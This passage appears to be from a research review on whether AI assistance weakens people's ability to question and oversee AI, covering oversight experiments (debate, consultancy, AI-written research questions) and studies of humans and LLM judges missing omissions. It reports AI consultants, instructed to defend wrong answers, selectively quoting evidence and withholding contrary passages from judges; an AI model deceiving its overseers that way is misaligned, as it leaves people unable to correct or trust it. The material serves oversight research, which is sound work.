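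The instructions may explain part of the difference. These students knew that they would be tested and that their performance would affect their pay, whereas Shen and Tamkin's programmers were paid a flat fee and told to finish as fast as they could. An overseer who has many approvals to get through in a short time is more like the programmers.

### What people asked for

At the end of the second fraction experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people how they had used the chatbot. The 61% who had mainly wanted answers solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, about as well as the control group did.

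People chose for themselves whether to ask for hints or answers, so these results don't show that only answers do harm. The 37 people who said they had not used the chatbot solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the control group. Neither group had used AI, so the chatbot's answers can't explain that gap. Unless the gap is due to chance, people who used the chatbot differently were already different, even though their pretest scores were similar.

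*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues that gives firmer evidence because it assigned the kind of help students received. About 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics. Those who practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot later scored 17% lower on an exam without AI than those who had never had the chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of solutions led to no detectable loss. Fan adds that the kind of help does not by itself determine how much a person thinks, because people can read hints passively or check a ready-made answer carefully.

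Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of how their programmers used the assistant and sorted most of them into six groups:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
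| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check code | 4 | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and people again chose their own approach. Still, the last row shows how counting questions alone can mislead a researcher. Those four people learned the least, but they sent between 5 and 15 queries each, so by count they would seem to be among the most inquisitive people in the experiment.

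In the ordering puzzles, people who worked alone for longer before asking for help improved more, but the number of requests did not predict improvement once Wu and colleagues had accounted for starting ability. One extra minute of working alone, out of the 20, was associated with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers in the final phase. This is only a correlation, because the researchers randomised the price of help but not how long people thought before buying it. More persistent people may both think for longer and learn more. People requested help by clicking a button, so there was no wording to analyse.

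In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) analysed the wording of people's messages to an AI assistant. People played from a set position in Connect Four or Othello with an assistant that had access to the best move, then played from similar positions alone. The researchers labelled each message by its purpose, so "What should I do now?" counted as a request for the solution, while ruling out a move because the opponent could then block a diagonal counted as thinking aloud.

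Among the 111 Othello players who had an assistant, those who thought aloud in a larger share of their messages played better alone (a correlation of 0.36), and those who asked for the move more often played worse alone (−0.22). While the assistant was there, however, asking for the move went with better results (0.38) and thinking aloud was unrelated to results. The assisted games were therefore a misleading guide to which habit went with playing better alone.

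The number of questions people ask is a poor measure of their questioning skill, as two Othello players whom Li and colleagues chose as extreme cases show. One sent five messages, "where?!" and then "now?" four times. This player won the assisted game with 33 of the 64 discs but averaged 24 without the AI. The other sent six messages, one of which asked whether edge squares are usually better than middle ones, and never asked for a move. That player lost the assisted game with 19 discs but averaged 36 without the AI, which tied for the best result in the study. Their message counts are nearly identical, and also partly artificial, because the researchers required every Othello player to send at least five messages.

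Sorting messages by type is better than counting them, but it can also mislead. "I'm thinking c8, is that any good?" is classed as thinking aloud, yet such messages usually led the assistant to name the best move, while messages asking why a move had failed rarely did. Li and colleagues did not find that either kind predicted later play.

The Othello results also don't show a general loss. On average, players who had used the assistant did about as well alone as a group of 100 people who had never had it. Those who thought aloud in at least 40% of their messages did better than that group by 1.78 discs per game. Thinking aloud may have helped them, or they may have been people who pay close attention to the board. The researchers checked for earlier skill but measured it only crudely.

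Participants in all of these experiments had to ask, or at least click, before the AI helped. Shen and Tamkin saw programmers reread the instructions and rewrite their queries, sometimes for several minutes. They suggest that this effort may help people learn, and they expect a greater loss of knowledge with agents and autocomplete, where users don't have to write a query. If they are right, anticipatory assistance should do more harm than the chatbots in these experiments, but they did not test this.

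### Fact-checking ten days later

One study, *Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026), does compare a ready-made answer with help that people had to steer. In it, 961 Americans judged whether news claims were true, false or impossible to settle on the evidence. One group read a verdict and supporting evidence from Althea, an AI fact-checking system. Another used Althea as a guide, choosing which checks to run and giving provisional judgements along the way. A third group searched for themselves, and a fourth read unrelated news. About ten days later, those who returned judged new claims without any tools.

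| Correct judgements | First session | New claims ten days later |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made verdict | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| Guided exploration | 83.5% | 58.7% |
| Own search | 73.2% | 77.1% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% |

The two AI groups did much better than the others at first. Ten days later, they were no better at judging new claims than people who had read unrelated news, but not significantly worse. So the AI's help taught them nothing that lasted, though it did not measurably damage the ability they started with.

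Whether people had received a verdict or steered the checks themselves also made no difference. This is some evidence against the idea that help is less harmful when people have to ask for it, although one short session may be too short to show a difference. Churina and colleagues write that the guided group kept its habit of checking claims in several ways. But their follow-up measure includes only the size of any change, not its direction, so a sharp drop in checking would also count as persistence.

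The high score for people who searched for themselves is the least reliable number in the table, though it looks like strong evidence for practice. The researchers recruited this group later, so they did not assign people to it at random. Only 46% of its members came back for the second session, compared with 67% to 75% in the other groups, and those who returned may have been better fact-checkers to start with. Churina and colleagues report that the advantage holds even under pessimistic assumptions about the people who dropped out, but that doesn't solve the problem of separate recruitment. The instructions also let this group use any tools, which could have included chatbots.

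### An experiment on people's own questions

In all of these tests, the researchers supplied the question, whether it was a fraction, a quiz item, a board position or a claim, so the tests measure how well people answer questions rather than whether they think to ask them. Someone could get worse at fractions and still be just as good at noticing that a contract summary doesn't mention termination. Someone could also answer every question about termination correctly but never think to raise the subject.

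In the experiments with known session lengths, people also used the AI for at most 35 minutes. Studies of physicians who routinely use AI are closer to everyday use, but they lack random assignment. The closest precedent for a longer experiment is a 12-week chess course that Contractor and Reyes mention, in which some students only received automatic AI tips at key moments, while others could also ask for help. But chess players have to answer the same question in every position, which is what move to play.

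A direct test could have people who approve purchases at small firms each review four supplier agreements a week for six weeks. Researchers would randomly assign them to three groups. The first group would receive a summary, warnings and suggested questions from an AI model with each agreement. The second would use the same model, which would have read the agreement but would respond only to what they type. The third would have only the agreement.

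The researchers would test everyone before the six weeks, straight afterwards and a month later. Each time, people would read an AI-written summary of an unfamiliar agreement, with several important terms removed, and write down what they wanted to know before signing, without an assistant or suggested questions. Judges who did not know which group a person was in would decide whether a truthful answer to any of the person's questions would reveal each missing term. For example, a truthful answer to "How do we get out of this?" would reveal the termination clause. A limit of five questions would stop people from doing well just by writing a long list. The judges should also give credit for good questions that the researchers had not anticipated.

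Telling people to write questions prompts them to ask, and real overseers seldom get such a prompt. In a second task, people would therefore approve or reject an agreement based on its summary, with the option to ask questions first. Fan proposes a similar measure, how often people start checking something without being prompted. The researchers would answer any questions truthfully and record both wrong approvals and wrong rejections. This would show whether a change in people's questions also affected their decisions. Repeating the test with another kind of document, such as a coding agent's report on its work, would show whether the effect extends beyond contracts.

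If the first group's questions revealed fewer missing terms than the no-AI group's, that would be evidence of lost ability. If the group that had to ask for help did just as badly, the cause would be AI help in general rather than unrequested help. The first group might also do best, because six weeks of warnings about termination clauses could teach people to look for them.

Such an experiment would have to be large. Fan advises planning for effects of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations in real use. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, a study needs roughly 16/d² people in each. That is 400 per group for an effect of 0.2, or 1,200 across three groups, and 1,600 per group for an effect of 0.1. If 30% of people dropped out, the researchers would need to recruit about 1,700 people even to detect the larger effect. They would also have to supervise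 the tests, because in Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

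## Experiments with people overseeing an AI's answers

An overseer has to decide whether an AI's answer is right, often on a subject where the AI has more expertise, whereas people in the removal experiments mostly had to solve problems themselves. Researchers who study scalable oversight test how well people judge such answers by giving them a question, an AI's answer and some way to check it. In several of these experiments people could also question the AI, so the results are the most direct evidence on whether an overseer's questions lead to better judgements.

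### Early results

The earliest of these experiments are dated, because they used models far weaker than today's, or people in place of AI. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Samuel Bowman and colleagues had people answer difficult multiple-choice questions while chatting with a language model. These participants did better than either the model alone or people working without it. Bowman's team thought that cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts had helped, according to *Confirmation Bias* (2026) by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues.

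In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues used people as both experts and judges. Only the experts could read the story the questions were about. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time in debate and 74% in consultancy, where a single expert argued for the wrong answer half the time. The researchers traced 52% of the errors in consultancy to experts obscuring the relevant evidence. Bowman's participants seemed to do well by asking good questions, but a skilled expert could often keep Michael's judges from learning what they needed.

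### Who asks the questions, and whether anyone answers back

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave the experts' role to AI models and varied who asked the questions. Each item was a question about a science-fiction story, with two possible answers. GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading model, had the whole story and the judges had none of it. The model could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotes were genuine. Debates and consultancies both lasted three rounds and had the same word limit. In the final test, 21 people made 953 judgements across four set-ups:

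| Set-up | AIs arguing | Who asked questions |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, fixed transcript | Two | Nobody |
| Debate, interactive | Two | The human judge |
| Consultancy, fixed transcript | One | GPT-4-Turbo |
| Consultancy, interactive | One | The human judge |

Judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. In debate, they did equally well whether or not they could ask questions. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, because questions let judges steer the debaters towards what they are least sure of. The debaters may have already covered what judges wanted to know, or the judges' questions may not have been good enough to add anything.

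In consultancy, it made no significant difference whether the human judge or GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions. This suggests that an AI can sometimes question a consultant about as well as a person can, not that the questions were useless, since both versions included them. But GPT-4-Turbo was asking on the judge's behalf, had not read the story and had no answer to defend, unlike a chatbot that suggests follow-up questions to its own answer.

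Khan and colleagues then read the transcripts of all 161 wrong judgements. In 74% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to draw key evidence out of an AI that was defending the wrong answer. Judges made mistakes in 22% of all consultancies, and the AI defended the wrong answer in about half of all consultancies, so this failure occurred in roughly a third of the consultancies where the AI was wrong. Only 14% of the errors involved gullibility, where a judge went along with the AI without plausible evidence.

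The AI typically quoted passages that seemed to support its answer and avoided those that disproved it. When the judge asked for evidence on the other side, the AI often gave none, and the judge could not tell whether it was honest and had nothing to add or was hiding something. In a debate, the opponent had also read the story and could quote the missing passage. When judges got a debate wrong, it was usually because the honest side had chosen poor quotes (67% of errors).

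These judges knew exactly what was in dispute and asked about it, but couldn't get a useful reply. A better question would help the manager in the contract case more than it would have helped them, as long as the assistant isn't trying to hide anything.

Khan and colleagues also tried different numbers of rounds, up to six, with AI judges. Extra rounds made judgements more accurate in consultancy but not in debate. The researchers suspect that further questions made the judge less inclined to agree with the consultant. But each round also added arguments and quotes, which may explain some of the improvement.

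The results also depend on quotes that the judge can trust. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, an AI could invent a version of the story in which its answer is correct. In a later version of *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), they add that debate might not work as well when there is far more evidence to draw on, such as the published literature on a scientific question. A forty-page contract is more like one of their stories, because either side can quote a clause and the manager can look it up.

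### Whether cross-examination explains the early success

Recchia and colleagues doubted that cross-examination was the main reason Bowman's participants did well. They counted in the transcripts how many messages people sent before answering each question. The extended version of their paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), reports the averages for a test of factual knowledge, a test of reading comprehension, and a replication that used a stronger model.

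| Average messages sent | When the person was right | When the person was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Factual test, original | 4.52 | 5.60 |
| Factual test, replication | 3.61 | 5.80 |
| Reading test, original | 4.53 | 4.54 |
| Reading test, replication | 4.35 | 4.59 |

On the factual test, people who sent more messages were significantly less likely to be right, and in the original data participants did best when they sent none. They were also right less often when they reset the conversation, which lets a person cross-examine a model without its earlier answers influencing the next one. On the reading test, the number of messages made no significant difference.

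Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the factual questions themselves when they knew the answer, and otherwise accepted the model's answer. This strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, even if the person never spots a mistake in the model's answers. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions, and the model gets 60% right whether or not the person knows the answer. Alone, the person would score about 55 by guessing the rest, and the model would score 60. If the person answers the 40 and copies the model on the rest, they score 40 + 36 = 76. The advantage shrinks as models improve, because the person knows the answer to fewer of the questions the model gets wrong.

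However, the message counts don't show that asking questions made people less accurate. A hard question makes a person more likely to be wrong and also gives them more reason to keep asking. The same pattern could therefore appear even if every extra message improved their chances of being right, and Recchia and colleagues do not report adjusting for question difficulty. A fairer test would randomly limit how many messages people can send and compare their answers to the same questions. The reading test fits this explanation. People had five minutes to read a story too long to finish in that time, so they could rarely answer from what they already knew, and fewer questions were easy enough to need no conversation.

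Recchia's team also ran a preliminary experiment in which 192 people questioned GPT-3.5, an older model, about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each person got four questions, each with two possible answers. The model had answered one of the four wrongly when the researchers asked it directly. The instructions taught Bowman's techniques, such as quizzing the model on specific facts and then resetting the conversation. People answered about 55% of the questions correctly before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, but the model alone scored 75%.

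Even so, some of the cross-examination worked. The model's original answer was wrong in 192 cases, and people ended up with the right answer in 72 of them. In 20 of those 72, the model happened to support the right answer this time. In another 40, people drew out contradictions or pieced together the answer from the model's replies. Questioning therefore seems to have helped correct about a fifth of the model's wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that deceives competently or whose mistaken beliefs are consistent with each other.

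Half of these people had also read the model's arguments for both answers before asking anything. They were no more accurate overall than the other half, but they did better on the questions the model had got wrong. Reading both arguments, a small form of debate, seems to have given them a reason to doubt the model on those questions.

### Research questions written by the AI

In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues tested whether an AI can help people check its answers by suggesting what to look up. They hired 106 freelancers in Britain to answer 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, and each had two possible answers.

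For each question, people first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then read an answer from GPT-4, which the researchers described as "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and gave a new estimate. Next, they spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI and gave a final estimate. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75%.

Half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw six research questions with each answer. GPT-4 had written these to help people check its reasoning and marked each as high, medium or low priority. Participants didn't have to request the questions, so they were a form of anticipatory assistance. The other half had to decide for themselves what to look up.

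One task was to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." GPT-4 chose the sentence with *klaku* because the other used *krixa*, which it translated as "scream". Its high-priority research questions were about the exact meaning of each word. A low-priority one was whether any Lojban idioms might affect the translation.

| Correct final answers | With the AI's research questions | Without them |
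|---|---|---|
| Everyone (106 people) | 73% | 74% |
| First wave (67 people) | 72% | 74% |
| Second wave (39 people) | 75% | 74% |

The AI's questions did not improve people's scores. Recchia and colleagues planned the experiment to detect a gain of about eight percentage points, but scores varied so little between people that a gain of more than a point or two is unlikely. Participants each spent roughly 16 hours on research and did no better than if they had accepted GPT-4's answer every time, which would have given them a score of 75%.

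In the first wave, people with the AI's questions did significantly worse than those without them. The researchers then changed the instructions and the pay. Everyone received $17.50 per question in both waves, but people in the second wave could also earn $15 for each correct answer on nearly all questions. They could stop early once they were sure, whereas people in the first wave had to spend any remaining time checking the AI's claims.

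The bonus does not seem to have made people more accurate in general, because those without the AI's questions scored 74% in both waves. It may have led the other group to choose more carefully among the suggested questions. But the second wave was small, and the change between waves could be chance.

Part of the problem was that many of the AI's questions were not very useful. Recchia and colleagues asked experts to assess the lists for the 12 items that GPT-4 had got wrong. On average, the experts thought 39% of the research questions, or just over two in each list of six, were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among the questions marked high priority, the figure was only 55%.

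Each of the 12 lists had at least one useful question, so a person who thoroughly researched all six questions on a list should have had a chance of finding the mistake. But many of the questions would have taken a long time to research, and people had about 20 minutes. Someone who spent that time on two or three unhelpful questions could finish without looking into the point that mattered.

The suggested questions also seem to have made people doubt GPT-4's right answers more, but not its wrong ones. Over the course of each item, people with the suggested questions moved less towards GPT-4's right answers than the other group did, while both groups moved towards its wrong answers to the same degree.

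This result applies to questions from a 2023 model. A stronger model might write better ones, but they could still miss a weakness that the model missed when writing its answer.

### Becoming surer of wrong answers

Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. In one such case, a participant explained, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Another used all of the AI's research questions, found nothing that disputed its answer and concluded that it must be right.

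Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. These people had good reason to expect the AI to be right, and may have become more confident in its whole answer whenever they could confirm any part of it. If GPT-4 defined a legal term correctly and then misapplied it, looking up the definition would have reassured them without exposing the mistake.

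A person can reasonably become more confident in an answer after searching for problems and finding none. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers and 25 are wrong. Research exposes 10 of the wrong ones and never casts doubt on a right one. Of the remaining 90 answers, 75 are right, so the person should be 83% confident in each of them, up from 75%.

But average confidence in the 25 wrong answers should still fall. It rises to 83% for the 15 that people still haven't found to be wrong after research and drops to zero for the 10 that they have, so the average is (15 × 83 + 10 × 0) / 25, or about 50%. In the experiment, average confidence in wrong answers rose. Either people gave too much weight to supporting evidence, or they found sources that supported the wrong answers. The experiment had only 12 wrong answers, so a few misleading web pages could have caused much of the rise, and the questions GPT-4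 got wrong may also be ones on which the web is misleading.

People's research had some value, since they moved less towards GPT-4's wrong answers than towards its right ones. But they had already seen the answer they were checking, and their searches tended to start from it.

Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied two to three times as much as those in the main experiment. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%.

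This group was tiny and the study did not assign people to it at random, so it cannot show that seeing the AI's answer made good researchers worse. The pattern still fits what we would expect if people rely on an answer that is right 75% of the time, since weak researchers would gain and strong ones would lose some of their advantage. The loss matters more for oversight, which depends on people who can tell when the AI is wrong.

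### When a critic helps

Another way to help overseers is to have a second AI criticise the answer. In Khan's experiment, the researchers told the consultants to defend a wrong answer half the time. Real assistants usually choose their own answers, as consultants do in open consultancy, and are right more often than not. This makes open consultancy harder to beat, and Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method had beaten it with human judges and a leading AI model.

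Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, did find such an improvement, but with AI judges. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem and argued for its solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In some runs, the judge also received comments from a critic, which was free to agree or disagree with the solution.

The researchers tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. In three, adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. The judge accepted fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. In the other two, the critic made no significant difference.

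Elasky and colleagues think a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the criticism rather than just summarising it. In the two pairings where the critic did not help, the judge checked claims much less often after the critic had commented. This closely resembles automation complacency, though the judge here is a machine. Both conditions failed in those two pairings, so the experiment cannot show which one matters more.

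A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. In a small preliminary test, letting the AI judge ask questions between rounds had no significant effect either. If people respond the same way as the AI judges, a short, unrequested critique could help a busy overseer more than extra time to ask questions. But people might also check less because a critic seems to have checked already, as two of the five judges did.

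*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. Participants judged claims about unfamiliar developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft. Each chose between two statements before and after seeing either one AI argue for one of them (consultancy) or two AIs debate them. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy.

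The rise in accuracy with debate is statistically significant, but the evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, and with so few people, a nine-point gap in final accuracy could easily be due to chance. The debate group also started below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve. Carro and colleagues also found that discussing a debate with other people made no difference to accuracy, which was 63% before the discussion and 62% after. They did not compare people who asked questions with people who only read.

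### Questions to a lone AI

Human questions may matter little when the AI has an opponent, and more when it is the only source. Khan's judges did just as well in debate without asking any questions. In consultancy, where there is only one AI, most of their mistakes involved evidence that the judge's side had failed to draw out. Recchia's preliminary experiment also used a single AI, and people's questions helped correct some of its wrong answers.

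This inference draws on separate experiments, and a direct test could overturn it. Khan's fixed consultancies included questions from GPT-4-Turbo, so they don't show how people would have done if nobody had questioned the consultant. Adding a consultancy with no questions would show how much questioning helps in each set-up. Having some people ask their own questions and others use the consultant's suggestions would show whether it matters who thinks of the questions.

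If the distinction holds, losing the ability to ask good questions would do the most harm to people who rely on one assistant, like the manager in the contract case. But none of these experiments varied how much anticipatory help people had received beforehand, so they can't show whether such help makes people worse overseers. Recchia and colleagues came close to testing this. For several weeks, half of their participants received AI-written research questions, while the other half had to think of their own. But the study didn't end by having everyone check a set of answers without suggestions.

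## Experiments on noticing what an AI left out

People who checked GPT-4's answers in Recchia's experiments could see the claim in doubt, such as a wrong translation. When an AI leaves something out, the reader has no claim to check, so the manager in the contract case had to think of termination without help.

How hard an omission is to notice also depends on whether the missing fact is in the source document. The termination clause was in the agreement, so anyone who compared the agreement with the summary line by line would have found it. But if the supplier was also close to bankruptcy and neither document mentioned it, the manager would have to think of asking about the supplier's finances. Most experiments cover only facts missing from a summary of a known source, because researchers can then be sure what is missing.

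### How often people notice

More than 100 health systems use AI to help with doctors' inboxes, including by drafting replies to patients, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. This is a form of anticipatory assistance because the draft is ready before the doctor asks for it. In 2025, Joshua Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors catch the mistakes in such drafts. In their simulation, described in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages before "sending" them.

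Four of the drafts contained a serious error. One misspelt the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines. The other two lacked an urgent warning. One concerned a patient with signs of a possible blood clot. The other offered generic advice about stomach viruses when a child had textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

On average, physicians missed two-thirds of the errors, and only one of the 20 corrected all four. Five noticed what was wrong with the draft about the child. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, point out that the physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. People may therefore be no worse at noticing omissions than at noticing false statements. But the comparison rests on 80 judgements (20 physicians,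 four errors each), so chance could easily have hidden a gap of ten percentage points.

To notice the missing warnings, the physicians had to use their training to recognise the emergency from the symptoms described in the messages, because comparing documents would not have revealed it. All of them worked from drafts, so the study does not show how many would have missed the emergency when writing the reply themselves. Of the physicians, 90% found the drafts trustworthy, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty ones without editing them.

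Fox and colleagues also collected figures from other studies. Clinicians caught only 50.4% of the omissions in a summary, even when they read it alongside the patient's record. Twelve radiologists caught an average of 61.8% of the words missing from radiology reports, where a missing word usually leaves a visible gap in the sentence. These tasks are too different to rank.

An older experiment suggests that this has little to do with AI. In 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, ending with "all other problems", and asked how often each was the cause. Some people got a version without several of the main causes. They should have added the whole share of those causes to "all other problems", but they added only a small part of it. Experienced mechanics also underestimated how much was missing.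 Every version included "all other problems", so a general reminder that there may be more to consider did not make up for the missing causes.

### Deciding what counts as missing

Doctors also use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the medical note. In a two-month pilot reported in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them. They had been at the consultations, so they could check the notes against memory. They reported accidental omissions in 18% of the notes, according to *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026).

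*One note in three* measures how often scribes make errors. The researchers ran 142 acted, simulated or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. An AI model searched the notes for errors, and a panel of models then tried to refute each one. At least one error survived this check in 31.3% of the notes, and an omission survived in 15.4%, close to the physicians' figure.

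However, omissions made up only 23.1% of the confirmed errors, compared with 54% to 86% in other audits. Differences between the scribes may explain some of this gap, but so could the reviewers' standards. When Fox and colleagues used the same model and notes but told the reviewer to be lenient instead of strict, the share of suspected errors it accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. A wrong dose is an error by almost any standard, but whether a note should mention that the patient sleeps badly depends on what the note is for and who will read it. An overseer who asks an AI whether anything important is missing lets the AI decide what counts as important.

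### Whether another AI notices

Developers often use a second model, known as an LLM judge, to check an AI's output against its source and report any problems. Fox and colleagues, who build evaluation tools commercially, tested whether such judges notice omissions. They started with notes on consultations, revised them until they contained the important facts in the transcript, then made copies with one change each. They removed a fact from 293 of the copies they tested and added or altered something in another 202.

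The measure was how often a judge scored the changed note below the complete version, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.5. Eight versions of a simple judge got between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

In real use, a judge has no complete version of the note for comparison. The version of the judge that did best on pairs flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes, so its flags were nearly useless. Another version flagged 42.3% of notes with an omission, but also 32.1% of complete ones. Explicitly telling a judge to report significant omissions helped a little, as did asking it eight times and combining the answers, but neither made the judge usable.

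Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had earlier found a similar weakness outside medicine in *AbsenceBench*. They removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, then gave 14 models both versions and asked which lines were missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, scored 69.6% on a measure that penalises both overlooked lines and wrongly reported ones. When they inserted lines into poems instead, all three models they tried scored nearly 99.5%.

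Fu and colleagues suggest that this comes from attention, the mechanism that lets a language model draw on earlier parts of a text. The model can attend to an inserted line, but a deleted line leaves nothing to attend to. When they marked each gap with a placeholder, scores rose by 35.7% on average.

The models tested in *AbsenceBench* are long out of date, and current ones may find deleted lines easily. An ordinary file-comparison program can already find them, because each line either matches or doesn't. Summaries are harder to check for omissions because they reword the source and are supposed to leave most of it out.

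In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models that, unlike those in *AbsenceBench*, did not have the complete original. They planted errors in answer keys, such as lists of every word with a given meaning. Qwen2.5-14B caught 86% of the wrong words they had added but only 15% of the correct words they had removed. A larger version found 38% of the missing words but also suggested more than five unwanted additions for each key that was already complete. Some of those additions may have been correct, since the dictionary used for the keys lacks some synonyms. GPT-5.1, a stronger model, did not clearly find omissions more often than it raised false alarms.

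More capable models and more computing time help judges detect omissions. In the clinical benchmark, a simple judge built on Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.68 on omissions, compared with 0.59 for the same judge built on the main model. Letting the main model reason at length before answering raised its score from 0.57 to 0.67 on a subset of the notes. But both changes also made the judges better at spotting added or altered content, so omissions remained much harder to detect.

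### Turning an open question into a list

Fox and colleagues got better results by changing the task. First, a model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note. Another model removes duplicates and unsupported facts from the list and grades the rest by importance. A judge then looks for each fact in the note and checks again for any it did not find. If a critical fact is absent, the system flags the note.

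Suppose a patient tells a doctor about a three-week cough and an allergy to penicillin. The doctor finds that the patient's chest is clear, prescribes doxycycline for seven days, and tells the patient to come back in two weeks if the cough is no better and to go to hospital if they cough up blood. An AI scribe writes this note:

*Three-week cough. Chest clear. Doxycycline for seven days. Review in two weeks if no better.*

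Every word is correct, and a reader who asks "Is anything missing?" has nowhere to start. With a list of facts from the consultation, the same question becomes six easy ones:

| Fact from the consultation | Importance | Is it in the note? |
|---|---|---|
| Cough for three weeks | Supporting | Yes |
| Allergic to penicillin | Critical | No |
| Chest clear | Supporting | Yes |
| Doxycycline for seven days | Critical | Yes |
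| Return in two weeks if no better | Supporting | Yes |
| Go to hospital if coughing up blood | Critical | No |

The system would flag this note as missing the allergy and the hospital advice. The doctor could then add both in a few seconds.

A shorter version, found by an automated search for better prompts, uses a single prompt to have one model list the facts and then check them. It costs about a tenth as much per note but returns only a score, so the doctor learns that something may be wrong without learning what.

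| Method | Score on added or altered content | Score on omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight simple judges | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Simple judge on Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.96 | 0.68 | 19.9% | 2.1% |
| List, then check in separate steps | 0.66 | 0.80 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and check in a single prompt | 0.98 | 0.67 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

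The list alone explains less than a third of the improvement. When the researchers gave a simple judge the list but still asked for one overall score, its result on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. Asking for a separate answer on each fact raised it to 0.79. One missing fact out of about 38 hardly changes an overall score, so a single omission is easy to miss. People may have the same difficulty when they approve or reject a whole document at once, though the experiment did not test this.

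Even the better of the two methods missed nearly two-thirds of the notes with an omission. When the omitted fact was critical, it flagged 58.9% of the notes. Checking in separate steps is also poor at spotting invented content, because adding a false sentence doesn't remove any listed fact, so a developer would need to run an ordinary judge alongside it.

Both methods failed almost completely when a fact was missing from its proper section but appeared elsewhere in the note. For example, the scribe might leave the allergies section blank but write "doxycycline because of penicillin allergy" under the treatment plan. The judge finds the allergy there and doesn't flag the omission, but another doctor who checks only the allergies section will not see it. Checking in separate steps flagged none of the 57 notes like this, and the single prompt flagged four.

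On real notes from the three commercial scribes, checking in separate steps flagged 51.7% of those with a confirmed omission, but also 22.4% of those in which the census had found nothing wrong. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of these apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the census missed or its strict panel rejected, since real notes lack more of the listed facts than the repaired ones do. Fox and colleagues could cut the single prompt's false alarms to 5.2% by requiring a lower score to flag a note, but then it caught only 32.2% of the notes with confirmed omissions.

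### Who decides what goes on the list

Applied to the contract, the method would list the rule that a customer who leaves early must pay for all three years, and would find that the summary omits it. The manager would not have to think to ask about termination. But the summary also omits most of the other clauses, so the warning is useful only if the system can identify which omissions matter. When Fox and colleagues had the system flag notes missing either a supporting fact or a critical one, it also flagged 35.7% of the complete notes.

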